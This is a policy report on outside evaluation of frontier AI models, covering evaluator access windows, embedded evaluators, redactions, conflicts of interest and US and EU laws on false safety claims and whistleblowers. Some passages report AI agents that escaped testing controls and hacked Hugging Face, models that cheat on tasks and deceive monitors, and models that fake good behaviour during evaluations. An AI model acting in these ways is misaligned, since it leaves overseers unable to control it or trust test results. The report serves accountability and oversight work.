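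| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | 15 weekdays from first access to final report |

The last row comes from the dates in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio got access on Monday 26 October, delivered preliminary findings that Friday and sent its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. Working until the day before the launch would have given SecureBio only 16 weekdays.

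Whether this fell short of the standard depends on what counts as "substantially novel". SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability, so fewer than 20 days may have been reasonable. But nobody could have known that before the test, so a developer that sets the timetable in advance has to guess how dangerous its model will be.

Based on its first five days of testing, SecureBio told OpenAI that an early version of the model rarely refused one type of hazardous request when its outer filters were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. This was good for safety, but it meant that part of the first week's work described a version OpenAI had replaced.

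Hurried elicitation tends to make a model look safer. An evaluator who is short of time can instead decline to give an opinion, which is more informative than a clean result based on too little work. Apollo Research had access to Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its launch but decided not to provide a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

Longer access would not solve everything. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

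### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. That month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies also pledged in a White House document to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

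They asked for the same access that a company's highly privileged employees have, private conversations with staff, and direct communication with the board. They also wanted protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue even if the findings were unflattering. The signatories include several people who run or work for evaluators and would benefit from these terms. Most of the conditions also protect readers, since an evaluator that fears a lawsuit or the loss of its funding has a reason to leave things out.

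Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague.

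Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier gives them more information and lets them publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

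OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

The last column of the table is a judgement about what each arrangement could catch if the evaluator did the work well.

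| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | Publication | Falsification it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's May 2026 review for Anthropic | Cut passages, a draft internal review, written answers | METR indicated where it relied on non-public evidence | Omissions that make the public report misleading |
| METR's pilot with four developers | The most capable internal models and their reasoning | METR said whether redactions affected its conclusions | Claims that the models' behaviour contradicts |
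| SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra | Versions with and without safeguards | SecureBio published its own report | A greatly exaggerated refusal rate; weak elicitation |
| Anthropic, lowest tier | Material on a narrow question | Needs Anthropic's approval | Faults in that material, if Anthropic allows publication |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact | Inconsistencies in the information supplied |
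| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Roughly what internal risk teams see | Similar to the middle tier | Unreported runs, deleted questions, scores with no records behind them |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | What the agreed scope covers | Independent; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Falsification within the agreed scope |

Of these arrangements, METR's at Anthropic is the strongest against fabrication, because its staff can look for the transcripts behind a score. It seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3. METR sees more than samples of evidence, but AAL-3 would also require several auditors, full access to the models, and the right to examine any system or decision.

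It would not rule out a deception planned with METR's presence in mind. Staff could discuss the real results somewhere METR can't see or run the tests on machines it doesn't know about. METR could learn of this more easily from employees than from logs, so private interviews are important. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow them.

### Who controls the report

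Reuters reported in the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or safety practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR can publicly object to a redaction but can't reveal the redacted content.

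The companies have a reasonable case for some secrecy. According to Clubic, Anthropic argues that some details would help malicious people and that others, such as how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. It withholds its models' design because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, although it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR's embedded team works separately from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those colleagues can't see the team's work.

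Some of the most sensitive records, such as those of computer use, are also the best evidence of falsification. Reuters' sources described the same difficulty in general terms, saying that information a company regards as a trade secret may be relevant to the model's risks. A sensible compromise is to let the evaluator see the records and publish the conclusion without the figures in them. A competitor would learn very little from a statement such as "We found nine further runs that the system card does not mention."

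A right to object to redactions is useful only if the evaluator is willing to use it. METR admitted during the Hugging Face investigation that wanting companies to keep letting outsiders in had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An evaluator that has an office at the company, and may hope to keep it, faces similar pressure. The open letter suggests a firmer rule that would let companies redact only temporarily and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

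Anthropic's lowest tier has a more basic weakness. If a company can block publication, it can commission ten reviews and release the two it likes, just as a developer can test 27 variants on a leaderboard and show only the best. Both reviews could be honest and still give a false overall impression. Publicly listing each review when the company commissions it would make this selective release much harder.

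The approval rule is also hard to reconcile with SecureBio's principles, which say that developers have no authority to redact results to conceal unfavourable findings and that SecureBio publishes its own report where disclosure is appropriate. Those principles cover tests of models, so they may not strictly apply to its review of a chapter in Anthropic's risk report. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report, but the approval rule will face a harder test if SecureBio wants to publish something that Anthropic dislikes.

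Publication delays also matter. SecureBio's public summary of its GPT-6.2 Astra tests appeared on 2 December, 15 days after the model's release. OpenAI had the findings in time to act on them, but the public had to decide whether to trust the model before seeing them. If OpenAI asks an embedded assessor to delay publication, the assessor could at least announce immediately that a report exists.

### Who chooses and who pays

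In all these arrangements the developer selects the evaluator. Experts told Reuters that this calls the evaluators' independence into question. A company that expects trouble from one group can invite another, much as factories in Gujarat could shop around for a lenient auditor.

The usual defence of letting a company choose its evaluators is that few organisations know enough to do the job. Clubic reports that Anthropic requires deep expertise, including an understanding of how a model can spoil an evaluation by faking good behaviour. Evaluators must also own no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. These are good requirements, but the company being evaluated decides who meets them.

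The open letter goes further and says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. That could be a problem for Faculty, which Anthropic has announced as a partner for testing its models. Faculty belongs to the consulting company Accenture, so its independence depends partly on how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic. A nonprofit such as METR can avoid this conflict more easily.

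The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 itself lets serious conflicts through. Its checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He gives three examples:

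- One member of METR's team assessing Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but the checklist answer was still "No".
- A researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR worked on the report that assessed OpenAI and three other companies. His recent employment does not appear in its AEF-1 checklist.
- A former consultant to OpenAI, credited as a contributor on the GPT-4o system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

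None of this shows that anyone changed a result. Bak-Coleman's criticism is about what readers are told, and on that point it is convincing. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. A shortage of experts may justify using former employees as evaluators, but it can't justify leaving their history off the form, since disclosing it doesn't reduce the expertise available. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes beyond disclosure and proposes waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

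A competitor's influence could also distort a result, by making a developer's models look more dangerous than they are. AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, received investment from Anthropic in April 2025. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. An evaluator in that position would have a motive to exaggerate the danger of OpenAI's models, so its ownership matters even when its report is harsh.

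SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and works for others without payment. It discloses which companies pay and never accepts money that depends on the results. This removes the most direct financial incentive to report favorable results, but Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does not address the pressure companies can put on evaluators by controlling future access, which applies to unpaid evaluators as well.

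Charitable funding would help evaluators do without developers' money, but an article in Tech Policy Press calls it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. The article proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund instead, starting with the Frontier Model Forum. No single developer could then punish an evaluator by withdrawing its fee, although the developers' own association, if it ran the fund, might still avoid evaluators that all of them disliked. Charitable donors can also own stakes in AI companies, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose this.

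An evaluator with more clients depends less on any one of them, but each client then has more reason to keep secrets, as Anthropic does with the design of its models. Clients would still worry about leaks even if a public body appointed the evaluators.

### Six people at Anthropic

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, while admitting the parallel is imperfect. Krell replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners, and that METR's six will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also have a regulator's legal powers, whereas METR's main power is to publish.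 John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the oversight that people had been asking for.

A small team is more likely to catch falsification when it is common. Suppose a team of six has time to check 30 of the 200 results in a system card, chosen at random, against the original logs. If ten of the 200 are false, the team has about an 81% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance is 15%. The team could therefore expose frequent falsification fairly reliably, but would probably miss a single false result.

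A single false number could have allowed the release. The audit team is more likely to catch it by first checking every result on which the release decision depended, perhaps ten or twenty, and then spending the rest of its time on a random sample that the company can't predict. The team would need the records of the decision as well as the test logs, because otherwise the company could mislead it about which results mattered.

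## Laws, agreements and protection for insiders

Suppose an employee sees a colleague delete failed questions from a safety test. The law may ban the false result, require an outsider to check it, or protect the employee who reports it. Legal texts show who has these duties and powers, but not whether anyone complies. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| | Status | False safety statements | Outside checks | Insiders |
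|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk | Not required | Protects safety staff who report to certain people |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar ban | Not required in the final version | Apparently no specific protection |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force, with fines scheduled from August 2026; Code voluntary | Fines for misleading the European Commission | Expected by the Code, with two exceptions | General EU whistleblower law applies |
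| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Not covered | Promised | Not covered |

### When a false statement is unlawful

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It forbids them to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

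The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A developer could therefore break this law by misreporting how often its model refuses bioweapons requests, but probably not by misreporting its score on conversations about self-harm.

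A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but unreasonable statement can still be unlawful. The federal definition of research misconduct is more lenient because it excludes carelessness unless the person knew of the risk.

Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests in the earlier example were about biological weapons. Deleting 50 questions or inventing 990 refusals would almost certainly break the ban if the difference between 94% and 99% was material. Reporting only the run with safety instructions on might break it too, because an accurate number can still mislead. The developer with the faulty grader would have to show that it was reasonable to publish without checking the grades. The ban also covers exaggeration, so a developer could break it by inventing a dangerous result to make its model look powerful.

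The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the penalty applies only to those above the revenue threshold. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A $1 million penalty alone would deter a false pass worth $100 million only if the chance of detection were about 99%.

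Developers could respond to a ban on misleading statements by saying less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. They can do this in a system card. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require them to keep the transcripts used to calculate a score, whereas Good Laboratory Practice requires laboratories to keep their raw data.

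Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A false test score does not count as one. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Testing this allegation would require comparing the safeguards OpenAI used with those it had promised, since the text of the law can't show whether a developer has followed its framework.

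New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will add a similar ban, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A new state office will also be able to write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White (2026).

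Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a developer that breaches these duties, or that intentionally or negligently gives misleading information in reply to a formal request. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

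The European penalties are much larger than California's, but the European rule on misleading information covers only what a developer tells the Commission. A false figure in a public system card would not break that rule unless the developer repeated it in reply to a request. The false figure might still be evidence that the developer had not evaluated the model properly.

### California's suit against OpenAI

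On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it developed and tested its models, including those that attacked Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also calls the company's wider promises about safety and security deceptive. It alleges that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks and try to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These allegations concern the conditions of testing rather than a particular score, but readers rely on a developer's account of those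 conditions when deciding how far to trust its scores.

The suit relies on two laws that also apply outside AI. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

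The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out these were the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. If a court found one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties for the two named OpenAI entities would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but the orders to change practices and surrender profits probably matter more.

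OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face incident and strengthened its safeguards. In the quoted parts of his reply, he doesn't address whether the earlier assurances were accurate.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The admission supports the claim that oversight was weak. To show deception, California would also have to compare the monitoring with what OpenAI had promised and establish which tests those promises covered.

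Before suing OpenAI, Bonta served it with an investigative subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the state is right, even an investigator with the power to demand documents can struggle to get them.

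### Whether an outsider must check

SB 53 does not require an outside check. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could lawfully report that it used no outside evaluators, unless it had promised in its framework to use them.

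New York came closer to requiring audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit, with a published summary, among the act's requirements. However, the final version leaves the audit out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The audit would have covered the developer's safety protocols rather than checking each test result.

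The strongest expectation is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter says that signatories will have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- **A similarly safe model.** The developer can skip external evaluation if it shows that the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed.
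- **No suitable evaluator.** The developer can go ahead without one if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are sensible, but the developer is the first to judge whether they apply. A falsified result could help the developer qualify for the first, because a model that seems no more dangerous than its predecessor may avoid the outside test that would have exposed the falsification. Developers can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must still comply with the Act, which does not require an external evaluator.

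In the United States, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord promises independent assessment but does not legally require it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

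Under the accord, an external auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This could expose poor containment, but the auditor need not check the numbers in a system card. The accord does not name a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different amounts of scrutiny.

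The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Government tests would give the public a second result, but they would not necessarily examine how the developer produced its own.

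Federal action could also weaken the state rules. Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Licensing the auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws on who may audit AI. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organisations". Auditors can choose whether to apply, and the text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire a designated auditor. AB 1405 is closer to a licence, because from 2029 auditors must register before carrying out certain AI audits in California, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

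AB 1405 covers audits of the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes a review of whether a developer follows its safety framework under SB 53, but it might not include a simple test of a model's hacking skills.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argues that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Licensing can also set a minimum standard for auditors. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. This restriction partly answers Bak-Coleman's complaint that evaluators don't have to disclose recent jobs at the companies they assess. The state can also remove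 auditors who break the rules.

In Gujarat, certified auditors filed many false readings for the factories that chose and paid them, which suggests that licensing is not enough. SB 813 lets the audited company pay its verification organisation at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

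Registration could also shrink an already small pool of evaluators, and official criteria may lag behind new ways of testing models. The state must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers have useful expertise, but they also have an interest in rules that their employers can easily meet.

Developers may want an audit because it could help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit that met the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a reasonable reward for a rigorous audit, but it also makes a lenient one more valuable. To avoid false reassurance, SB 813 requires the state to say that publishing its criteria does not endorse any model.

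The system is still being built. Governor Gavin Newsom brought forward the deadline for publishing the designation criteria to May 2027. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organisations inside frontier companies to verify safety frameworks, risk assessments and the reports that accompany new models. Verifying those reports would be the most direct check on false results. Virginia is at an earlier stage. An April 2026 law requires a state commission to study the idea, according to Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes it.

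### What insiders can report

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A safety tester who saw a colleague delete failed bioweapons questions before the results were published would probably qualify.

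The tester could report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The developer could not punish the tester for the report or use a contract to prevent it. If the tester sued and showed that the report had contributed to a dismissal, the developer would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the tester anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

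The list of people to whom these employees can report does not include journalists or outside evaluators. An Anthropic employee who confides in METR's embedded team therefore relies mainly on the company's policy of encouraging such conversations for protection. According to the committee's analysis, amendments removed contractors from the protections, a significant gap when a contractor such as Irregular helps run the tests. Employees outside safety roles can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations.

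These rights may do little good if staff are afraid to use them. NPR reports that California's suit accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. No court has ruled on that allegation either. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of whistleblower reports, which will give some idea of how often employees use the law. A low number could mean that there was little to report or that employees were afraid to report it.

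MultiState says the final version of New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. The National Law Review lists a ban on retaliation, but it seems to describe the text before the amendment. EU law is broader than California's. The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of violations, and the directive also protects contractors and their staff. It allows people to go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report.

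SB 53 does not pay informants, but the US motor-vehicle safety programme can give them 10% to 30% of the money the government collects when penalties exceed $1 million. An award would be $150,000 to $450,000 on a penalty the size of the road safety regulator's $1.5 million fine against Cruise.

Rewards matter because an employee who reports fraud may lose their job, struggle to find another in a small industry, and lose money on company shares when the fraud becomes public. Rewards can attract weak claims, although the motor-vehicle programme pays only when a report leads to a penalty.

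Copying the programme into SB 53 would achieve little at current penalty levels. The programme pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million, which is the maximum for one violation, so an informant who exposed a single false statement would receive nothing. Five violations at the maximum would bring an award of $500,000 to $1.5 million, which might be less than the value of a senior employee's shares.
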